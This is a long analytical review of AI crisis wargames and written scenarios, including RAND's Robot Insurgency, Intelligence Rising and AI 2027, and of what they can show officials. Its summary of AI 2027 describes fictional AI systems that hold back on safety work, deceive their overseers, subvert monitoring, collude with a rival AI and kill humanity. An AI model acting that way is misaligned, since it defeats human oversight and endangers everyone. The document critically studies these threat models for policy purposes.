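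Recording the players' probabilities would take a few minutes. Before the briefing, at the end of the exercise and six months later, each player could write down the chance of an attack like this within five years. At the end of turn 1, they could also write down separate probabilities that the attacker was China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. The six-month answers would be especially useful because the experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises ended up with inflated probabilities, and nobody knows whether a two-hour discussion has the same effect or how long it would last.

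The exercise shows more about what people do once they accept the premise. Officials and analysts found that they lacked a plan, could not analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, and would need help from private AI companies, where most of the expertise is. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

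The players' pessimism is harder to interpret because they thought a rogue agent might be almost unstoppable once it had spread so far, and the designers had chosen the extent of that spread. Dark Winter had the same problem, since its projection of a million deaths depended largely on the assumption that each case would cause ten new infections. Smith and colleagues planned to vary the conditions in later runs, for instance by letting players attribute the attack quickly or assuming that the government had already protected some infrastructure. If players with those advantages were still pessimistic, the designers' assumption about the agents' spread would probably be the reason.

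### RAND's later games

RAND has expanded the series. Around the time of its first published report, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* now refers to hundreds of simulations.

A later synthesis on loss of control draws on 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The five scenarios were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. Most of the donors behind Robot Insurgency also funded this work. RAND says the synthesis collects what players thought necessary to get through a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". Like the earlier report, it is mainly evidence of what people want once a crisis has begun.

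The 26 games were not all rehearsals of a rogue AI attack, since Robot Insurgency is not among the five scenarios, and in Cyber Surprise an AI system beyond its operators' control is only one of three explanations. Adding the 26 to RAND's other totals could also count some games twice. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, which ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and dealt with economic disruption. Both sets include the Business and Civil Society scenario, so some games may appear in both. Some may also appear in a third RAND synthesis, which covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios.

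Another RAND exercise helps to show that slow attribution is not specific to rogue AI attacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger over AI issues such as lost jobs and safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to attribute the campaign in time to respond because they found it hard to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart.

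Players in those games also concluded that hostile messages worked because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing. Distrust may also affect how officials respond to warnings. Officials who distrust AI companies might readily believe that a company's agents had escaped, or might suspect the company of exaggerating its product's power.

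The other exercise, Viral Uplift, left more room for disagreement about AI itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players' recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier or a game changer" for biological threats. They had to accept the pandemic but could still argue about how much difference AI made. Players in Robot Insurgency could usefully be asked a similar question, because they might accept the attack but doubt that AI agents could have carried it out without human help.

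### Criminals instead of rogue agents in Europe

The exercises with the most serving policymakers were about misuse. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed them for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that each of the three sessions had 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. That makes 45 to 60 officials in all, about three times as many as took part in Robot Insurgency.

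In the scenario, criminals use a fictional advanced model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In turn 2, a competing model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. It is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

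The scenario doesn't require anyone to believe that an AI system would act against people of its own accord, because the criminals supply the motive. The organisers knew about scenarios in which an AI does act this way, since they based the exercises on the 2026 safety report, which has a chapter on loss of control. Stephen Clare worked on both the report and the exercises, and Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria had written about loss-of-control emergencies with Somani and colleagues. The team may have chosen crime because officials would accept it more easily, or because the team considered it more urgent, so the choice doesn't show that European officials would have dismissed a rogue AI attack.

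Even when the culprit was familiar, the officials had trouble deciding what they were facing. They had no agreed threshold for when a wave of AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating that instead of responding. They also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves and had to depend on the developer, which had an interest in playing down the danger. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

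A loss of control would be harder to recognise if a government had no evaluators of its own, because it could not check a developer's claim that its agents were still under control. If the government had invested in the company, ministers would also have a political reason to believe the claim. The officials wanted independent technical expertise, and they thought public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to get more information from developers. Both would make ministers less reliant on the company's word when judging a report of a rogue AI.

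### A suspected incident at an AI company

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, held a crisis exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies. According to IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the exercise began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a leading AI company. The scenario then added signs of foreign interference and weak infrastructure, followed by the possibility that China had achieved AGI. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China.

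These players had to ask whether the intelligence was true before deciding on a proportionate response, so the exercise dealt with belief more directly than turn 2 of Robot Insurgency did. IST reports arguments about verification and containment but not how many participants thought the incident was real. The session opened with IST's own research on AI risks, which may have made a loss of control seem more likely to participants before they saw any intelligence.

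One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies, and that writing one to cover them all seemed impossible. Such remarks are common after these exercises and are evidence that people noticed a gap in preparation, but they could notice that gap and still think the event very unlikely.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) planned to use the results in research on loss of control funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. In a later publication, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, IST presented its work as shifting the subject "from theoretical concern to real risk". That aim gives IST, like the biodefence advocates behind Dark Winter, an interest in participants leaving more worried than they arrived. The exercise can still be informative, but this is another reason to record participants' estimates at the start.

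### What familiar elements add and leave out

The exercises differ in how much of the unfamiliar part of the story they ask players to accept.

| Exercise | Crisis | Culprit | Do players have to work out the culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Attack on vehicles, robots, water and power | AI agents that nobody controls | In turn 1 only |
| Cyber Surprise | Cyberattacks on the United States and Taiwan | China, an AI system beyond its operators' control, or a third party | Yes, and they never find out |
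| European exercises | Cyberattacks using a government-backed model | Criminals | No |
| IST's exercise | Suspected incident at an AI company | Uncertain, with signs of foreign interference | Yes |

All four surround AI with threats security officials already deal with, such as cyberattacks, criminals and rival states. This probably makes a scenario easier to accept. A Treasury official who knows little about AI can still discuss whether to close the banks. A blackout is also easy to picture, and in several of the psychological experiments, imagining an event made it seem more likely. In Robot Insurgency, much of the discussion concerned China, terrorists and critical infrastructure, which the players would have known how to discuss without any AI in the story.

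But none of the exercises measured the effect. A researcher could do so by giving two groups of officials the same account of a blackout, with foreign hackers as the cause in one version and a rogue AI agent in the other. Both groups would estimate how likely the event was and say whether they would spend a day preparing for it. If officials rated the hacker version as more likely and were more willing to prepare for it, the researcher could add China to the rogue AI version, perhaps as the country where the agent was built, and see whether the gap narrowed.

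Familiar elements could also make a scenario more acceptable without making loss of control any more credible. An official may think mainly about China throughout Robot Insurgency and leave convinced that the country needs better cyberdefences. That would be useful for the country's defences, but it would be a mistake to count that official among those who take rogue AI seriously.

The exercises also leave out much of what would have to happen before the crisis. Robot Insurgency assumes the agents' capabilities, propensity and environment, and rehearses only the recovery. Its players don't see the developer's test results or when somebody could have revoked the agents' credentials, although some runs ended with a discussion of how to prevent the crisis or make it less severe. In the European exercises, the criminals' intentions replace the AI system's propensity. IST's exercise starts closest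 to the origin of a loss of control, but it soon introduces foreign interference and a Chinese breakthrough.

None of the four is about a slow failure. If an AI system gave its overseers slightly misleading reports for a year, there might be no deaths, no obvious attack and no particular day when the Principals Committee had a reason to meet. Officials who have practised only for attacks may wait for casualties and a culprit, and so miss the first sign, which could be an unexplained entry in a developer's logs.

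## Intelligence Rising and what a game can show

RAND's Robot Insurgency starts after the attack has begun. Intelligence Rising, a game about competition between governments and AI companies, starts years earlier and lets players build the dangerous technology themselves. The *Intelligence Rising* web page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists three purposes for the game. The first is to make radically transformative AI (AI that would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did) and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in governments and companies. A game could make such a future feel plausible whether or not it is, so officials who play need to know what a game can establish.

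Most of the evidence about how the game goes comes from the people who run it. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games in a preprint, which the journal Futures published as *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025).

### How a game runs

The idea for Intelligence Rising came from a three-person role-play at Oxford in July 2017, which CSER recalls "did not end well". Shahar Avin, one of the three, began developing the game with colleagues in 2018. At first, players could choose any role and try anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox acknowledged that the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model".

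A 2019 workshop produced a structured version of the game. Four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and two companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each round represents two years and takes about half an hour. In each round, a team assigns its researchers to projects and takes two actions, at least one of them in public. An action can be almost anything a government or company might try, from lobbying to a naval blockade, and draws on the team's budget or its "hard", "soft" or "cyber" power. The game is a wargame, because the players' decisions change what happens next, though its designers call it a tabletop exercise.

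Dice rolls determine many of the results. In the players' introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a five or six on a six-sided die counts as a success. A team that needs only one success has about a 33 per cent chance with one die and about an 80 per cent chance with four.

Successful research unlocks new products and more advanced research. For example, a general language model makes automated propaganda possible, which increases a team's soft power. At the top level, teams can develop either AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals of its own accord, or an equally transformative collection of AI services.

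A team wins by developing either one safely or by keeping a three-point lead in one kind of power for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. The second kind of loss is the closest the game comes to loss of control. Safety research improves the odds, but a roll of the dice usually decides whether the system is safe. Players therefore experience the competition in detail, but the failure takes only a few seconds and nobody has to explain how it happened.

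### From a treaty to nuclear war

Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design Intelligence Rising, and several players published accounts of an online game with five players. The player representing China had expected the others, who came from an AI safety training programme, to be kind and keen to cooperate, and had asked for the role in order to outmanoeuvre them.

The American team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most research on more powerful AI and concentrate on safety. Meanwhile, China secretly built up its cyber power until it was close to winning. To prevent that, the American team told Alphabet it would overlook cyberweapons research, which the agreement prohibited. Alphabet went further and openly started work on AGI.

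China responded with cyberattacks and a conventional attack on Alphabet's headquarters. Alphabet had only enough research capacity left for one roll of the dice, which failed, and the United States attacked China with nuclear weapons. China's coalition still won through its lead in cyber power. It spent years checking the safety of its own advanced AI before a roll of a ten-sided die determined that the system was safe. The game ended with worldwide communist rule but without a loss of control.

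The war started partly because Alphabet's player, who had wanted to do the research in secret, didn't understand how secret actions worked. Gruetzemacher wrote afterwards that the move had caught him off guard and that violating the agreement so openly was less realistic. The game is therefore poor evidence that a real treaty would end this way. But it did expose a gap in the agreement, which covered only the four teams. The American players realised too late that other companies, controlled by the facilitator, would carry on with their research. A real negotiator could check a draft treaty for the same gap.

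### What players can contribute

The classic argument for wargames is that they expose such gaps. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong paraphrased the economist Thomas Schelling, who ran wargames at RAND, as saying that people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them, however intelligent they are. An analyst reviewing a plan alone will tend to miss flaws that depend on an idea the analyst has never had, but an opponent who is trying to win may have that idea.

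Schelling's point also limits what players can learn from a game about advanced AI. They are human, so they can't think of a move that would occur only to a more capable system. The Existential Risk Observatory complained that the analysts in RAND's extinction study were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves, and the complaint applies to players too. Twelve people playing a game will probably think of more possibilities than one analyst would, but the game can't show that their list is complete.

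Games can also persuade people in a way that reports seldom do. Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, two experienced wargamers, argued in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that players live through a story they help to create and so take its lessons to heart, for good or ill. One of the American players in the game described feeling helpless for two minutes as the agreement collapsed, and gaining a new gut sense of how such mistakes might end in disaster. The player would have felt this just as strongly if the facilitator had misjudged what China would do.

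Some evidence suggests that role-play can improve predictions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which experts and novices did badly when asked to imagine how the parties to a conflict would behave. When people took the parties' roles and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones much more often. But those conflicts had known outcomes, so the researchers could check the answers. The finding also concerns human decisions, so while it gives some reason to think that a good game could help predict how governments would behave in an AI race, it doesn't suggest that a game could predict whether an AI system would escape their control.

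### Patterns in 43 games

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups and four AI companies. The list of clients has no category for governments, although three come under "other". In at least 25 of the games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

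These players could make more realistic moves than people new to the subject, but they are a poor sample for learning whether sceptical officials find the scenarios credible. Gruetzemacher told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that he still wanted to bring the game to a Washington audience. However, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers.

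The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who had also helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17 of the 43. A fourth author, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator his own forms to refresh his memory. Each then listed his observations independently, though the three had been exchanging lessons for years, and they grouped the observations in a joint session. The study mostly reports that something happened in "most" or "quite a few" games, without counts.

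They remembered companies racing each other, telling governments that safety was important and then neglecting it themselves. Governments and companies stole each other's research, and whichever side was behind often attacked the leader near the end of the game. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computer chips led China to invade Taiwan. Better endings usually involved early cooperation between states, and in some games a pause before AGI prevented a catastrophe.

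Several of these patterns are hard to separate from the rules.

| Recurring pattern | Rule or ruling that may help produce it |
|---|---|
| Companies race to develop transformative AI | Developing it safely wins the game |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | The leader is about to win |
| At least one party breaks a treaty | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply |
| Governments act too late | Progress is fast, and companies create new problems unless governments act first |
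| Stolen research upsets the race | Teams can act in secret, and dice can decide whether a theft succeeds |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. The game is still informative, because players representing governments rarely took the initiative, even when they knew a lot about AI. But officials can't use the study to estimate how often real governments would fall behind, because the designers chose the speed of the race.

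The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, partly to lead players to conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that facilitators told players about this bias after every game. By 2024 the designers found that the exaggerated pace had been surprisingly accurate. This supports their assumption about pace, and is a reason not to dismiss a scenario merely because its timetable is dramatic. It doesn't support the game's other assumptions, such as how treaties fail or how likely an advanced system is to be safe.

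No team in Intelligence Rising ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about AI risk and had argued for safety while playing. They may have abandoned their caution under pressure, as real executives might, or they may just have wanted to win a game whose rules offered no victory for waiting. Running the same game with a shared victory for teams that wait would help distinguish the two explanations.

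### Why endings are not probabilities

If the facilitators give transformative AI a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe, about 40 per cent of the final rolls will end in catastrophe. Playing more games would provide no evidence about the real risk, because the results reflect the probability the facilitators chose.

Facilitators also influence events before the final roll. In the Paris game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players got that judgement, which may have been right, from the moderator rather than from playing the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators pushed stories in particular directions, both deliberately and unintentionally, and that the three of them were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

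They suggested comparing their results with games that other teams design. RAND has since produced one candidate, an AGI game about relations between states, which it describes in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025). If games with different rules, players and facilitators kept producing the same dispute, one team's assumptions would be less likely to be the cause. But designers who read the same research and share the same worries could still make the same mistake.

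### Whether players change their minds

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible". They thought that playing made it normal to discuss transformative AI in professional settings where people might otherwise consider it too speculative, and that players who arrived confident about the future of AI became more aware of how uncertain it was. They say these impressions come from conversations during and just after the games.

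Players' attention also tended to move from issues such as privacy and disinformation to catastrophic risks as a game went on. This doesn't show that their beliefs changed, because the technology in the game was becoming more dangerous. Many players did object, though, to a future in which one company became rich enough to control what happened next. The facilitators thought this objection might be a sound judgement about markets or a failure to imagine something unfamiliar, and pointed out that the East India Company had once been extremely powerful.

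The study documents changed attitudes most clearly among the facilitators. After years of running the game, they had become much more worried that an AI race could cause a war, and more willing to accept China winning one if Western states kept their autonomy. They had watched far more games than any player, so they had more chances to notice something they had missed. But they had also written the rules, so their new views may partly reflect assumptions they had built into the game.

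CSER says the team surveys players before and after games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a separate evaluation using surveys and interviews. The team does not appear to have published the results by October 2026, so there is no public measurement of how much, if at all, Intelligence Rising changes players' estimates of the risk, or whether any change lasts beyond the day.

### The CSIS experiment

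In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one of Dark Winter's organisers, ran a more controlled test, an experiment consisting of two crisis games. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that all 29 players had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple, another nuclear power.

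CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group learned how extensively Purple used AI in its national security system, while the other learned only that Purple had such AI. Purple's moves followed a script unknown to the players and escalated over three rounds from a standoff to large conventional strikes. The script made the games less like a contest with a real opponent, but it meant that both groups faced the same crisis.

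Each player first chose three responses from a menu of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. In later rounds, players chose military responses and rated the risk of nuclear escalation. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the type or severity of their first responses, in which parts of Purple's military network they targeted, or in their ratings of nuclear risk. But in the third round, players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional strikes.

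Random assignment can show that a piece of information caused a difference, which 43 games of Intelligence Rising can't do. But 29 players is a very small sample. If 50 per cent of all officials would choose an aggressive option with one briefing and 80 per cent with the other, an experiment with 14 or 15 people in each group would still miss the difference more than half the time. The one positive result is also uncertain. CSIS reported at least six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The players also discussed the crisis in their groups, so their answers were not fully independent.

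CSIS acknowledged that it needed more observations and a wider range of players, but it also concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that the national security community "needs to stop worrying about Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The experiment can't support either statement, because AI in the scenario was a tool of Purple's leaders and could not escape their control. The players therefore couldn't show whether they found such an escape credible.

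An earlier RAND game that Wong described seems to have had the opposite result, because its autonomous machines escalated the conflict in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage. But neither game tested a real military AI system. The two results differ partly because the designers asked different questions, and an official shouldn't weigh one against the other to decide whether AI causes escalation.

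### A comparable test for loss of control

Researchers could test whether a game makes loss of control more credible to officials by randomly assigning them to three groups. The first would play a game in which an AI system escapes its operators' control. The second would read an account of the same events, and the third would play a game of the same length about a different crisis. Comparing the first two groups would show what playing adds to reading. Comparing the first and third would show whether the subject matters or whether any crisis game makes officials more worried.

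Everyone would estimate the probability of a loss of control beforehand, straight afterwards and months later, and say separately whether it was worth preparing for. Researchers could also ask them to divide a fixed training budget between several threats, so that giving more to one would leave less for the others.

Such a study would need many more people than CSIS had. It would need about 170 officials in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share willing to prepare. The number would be higher if they played in teams, because teammates influence one another. Even then, the study would show only that the game had changed their judgement, not that the new judgement was more accurate.

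Intelligence Rising offers an easier test because its dice already assign endings at random. Researchers could compare games in which the final system had the same chance of being safe, but the dice produced a catastrophe in some and a success in others. If players who saw a catastrophe left with higher estimates of the real risk than players who saw a success, the result of the roll would have influenced their estimates. The team could check for this in the surveys it already collects, if facilitators recorded the odds and result of each final roll.

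## AI 2027: a written scenario that reached officials

A written scenario can reach far more officials than a game because it takes an evening to read and needs no facilitator. The most prominent one about loss of control is AI 2027, which a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published online in April 2025. It describes, largely month by month, how an American company turns AI research over to its own AI systems during 2027. In one of the two endings, a later system wipes out humanity in 2030. US Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario by May 2025.

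The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns that it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. They called the scenario their best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, but acknowledged that it was only one of many possible futures.

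### The story up to October 2027

A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that are especially good at AI research, so each one speeds up work on the next. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. In January 2027, a system called Agent-2 triples the usual pace. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain keeps the system in-house, but China steals it in February.

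The next system, Agent-3, is a better programmer than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Research still goes only four times as fast, mainly because experiments need computing time. Agent-3 no longer has to reason in English, so its overseers can't simply read its reasoning.

Officials in the story also have to judge a loss-of-control scenario. Many find superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) hard to take seriously, partly because it sounds like science fiction. In August 2027, a small group in the US government starts planning for a rogue AI, which officials consider "an unlikely scenario, but worth spending some time on".

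In September, OpenBrain completes Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at tasks but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it, so Agent-4 has goals that conflict with its instructions. It plans to design its successor to serve those goals. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some safety work when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Detectors pick up signs of deception and takeover in its internal processing, but they have given false alarms before.

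A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October. A committee of government and company representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

### Two endings and the loss of control

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. The US military deploys it widely because of rivalry with China. American and Chinese AI systems later agree on a joint successor, which both governments believe will keep the peace. By 2030 this successor controls a vast robot economy. It then releases biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

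In the "slowdown" ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. Staff cut the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, then question earlier versions separately. These versions tell contradictory lies, which give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Researchers then build systems that reason in English, and they read that reasoning to correct the training. Humans stay in control of superintelligence, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials holds that control.

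The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They didn't recommend either course.

The endings diverge at the vote, but humans don't lose control then. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. People could probably still have shut Agent-5 down that month, but most saw no reason to. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring and has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers. The story probably meets the strict definition of loss of control by then, about two years before the mass killing.

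The exercises run by RAND and others left out this kind of slow failure. In the race ending, the last good opportunity to act passes while the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier, more than two years before there are casualties that might prompt an official to act.

### The forecasts and exercises behind it

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The exercises made them specify what each party would do, but couldn't show how likely the result was, for the same reasons as in Intelligence Rising.

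AI 2027 bases its dates partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In early 2025, it found that this length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. AI 2027 projects that if the doubling continued to speed up, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take people years, with 80 per cent reliability.

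For each later milestone, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers alone would take to reach it, then how much AI would shorten that time. This method puts superintelligence in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. According to AI 2027, the progress it describes for that year could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. Its forecasts through the end of 2026 are better supported because they mostly extend existing trends.

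The title makes the forecast look more definite than it was. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. A year can be the most likely with a probability of only 15 per cent if the other 85 per cent is spread over many years. The authors added a note about the difference between the most likely year and their medians in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

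In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true than a specific one, but that a specific forecast can be valuable even if it is unlikely. Readers may mistakenly find the AI 2027 scenario more likely because of its detail, an error shown in experiments on the conjunction fallacy.

### What made it persuasive and what made it easy to dismiss

Specialists can check individual steps in AI 2027 because it gives specific numbers. For example, the Chinese thieves copy Agent-2 from about 25 servers, taking roughly 100 gigabytes from each at just under a gigabyte per second. A security engineer can confirm that each transfer would take about two minutes and consider whether the company would notice. This helps in judging whether the theft is plausible, but not whether China would attempt it in February 2027.

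Kokotajlo's record also gave readers a reason to take the forecast seriously. In August 2021, he published a scenario that anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander discussed its successes and failures in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. This record is evidence of skill at forecasting AI development, but nobody has yet shown skill at forecasting AI takeovers.

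Within two weeks of the scenario's release, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed it for Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*. Yoshua Bengio recommended reading the scenario as a way to notice important questions, but he added that nobody has a crystal ball and did not endorse its dates.

The rivalry with China was already familiar to officials. Beall (2025) told a House committee that its members were probably numb to headlines about the AI race. He described a race for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage as one "we understand". Officials could therefore accept much of the plot of AI 2027, including the theft and the arms race, without believing that an AI system would turn against its makers.

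The scenario's fictional form and its ending made it easier to dismiss. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) and introduced the subject by asking when Skynet would be fully operational. Douthat meant the comparison playfully, but an official could take it as a reason to stop reading. The date in the title also made it easy for critics to declare the whole scenario wrong if 2027 passed uneventfully.

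### Reading it, believing it and acting on it

Later that month, Vance told Douthat in another interview that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reported that he had read it. These reports are strong evidence that the scenario reached a very senior official, but much weaker evidence that it persuaded him. When Douthat asked about AI's downsides, he said he didn't want to talk about existential risk, according to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*. Vance therefore had little reason to say whether he found the takeover ending credible.

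Vance said in the interview that he didn't know whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause as well. He took the question seriously, which suggests that he thought some loss of control was worth considering. But his worry about China was common in Washington long before AI 2027, so he didn't necessarily get it from the scenario.

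The influence on Congress is harder to trace. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on 25 June 2025, recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", according to Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about the strategic surprise that could come from automated research and development, the process that drives the plot of AI 2027.

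Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Krishnamoorthi describing a bill he was working on, the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey laws that apply to humans. Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, cited Beall's testimony and called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Both members clearly considered loss of control worth discussing, and Krishnamoorthi was also working on legislation. But he had used a film to make his point, and Tokuda was responding to a witness. As with *WarGames* and Reagan's directive, the order of events is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it.

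In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement and much greater transparency from AI companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was good to recommend the right policy even to an audience that was "probably not going to listen".

### Disputes over the timeline and the speed of research

In June 2025, a critic who writes under the name titotal objected to the accelerating curve in the authors' timeline model. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete takes four months to double, and that each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is then:

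4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Twenty doublings, which increase task length about a millionfold, take 35 months, compared with 80 months at a constant rate. The total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches tasks of any length within that time, whether it starts from a minute or an hour. Titotal argued that such a curve largely determines the forecast before anyone adds data about current systems.

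The authors had reasons to expect acceleration. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings could be easier, and AI could speed up the research that produces them. But neither argument shows how fast the doubling time should shrink, and the forecast date depends heavily on that rate. In July 2025, the authors moved the median of their forecast a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December, they corrected a graph that had mistakenly shown a curve their model didn't produce, and released a new model.

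The acceleration after March 2027 also depends on how much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments. If programming took 75 per cent of researchers' time, making it instantaneous would make research only four times as fast. To make research 50 times as fast, as Agent-4 does, AI would have to cut the total time by 98 per cent.

AI 2027 accepts that computing power would be a severe bottleneck, but argues that AI systems would need fewer experiments because they would also choose better ones and learn more from each. For speeds above about 25 times the normal rate, it assumes that AI would be better at this than the best human researchers, and it calls its numbers highly uncertain. The argument depends mainly on whether better judgement can replace that many experiments, and existing programming tests provide little evidence about this.

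### Disputes over the takeover and AI as a "normal technology"

RAND's four requirements for extinction are a useful check on the race ending. By 2030, AI controls factories and weapons, has won people's trust and no longer needs their labour. It kills people because they are in the way, not because it wants extinction for its own sake. RAND objected that a pathogen would miss isolated people, but in the story drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines. The story is therefore more complete than most accounts of extinction, although this shows only that it is plausible, not that it is likely.

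Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that AI 2027 makes takeover too easy. He said AI that could design a pathogen could also help people build better defences, such as air filters and early detection of disease. In the scenario's race ending, however, people have already let the hostile system run much of the economy and the military, so their defences might depend on it too. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest if several independent AI systems exist and some remain under human control, whereas the two main rival systems in AI 2027 conspire with each other.

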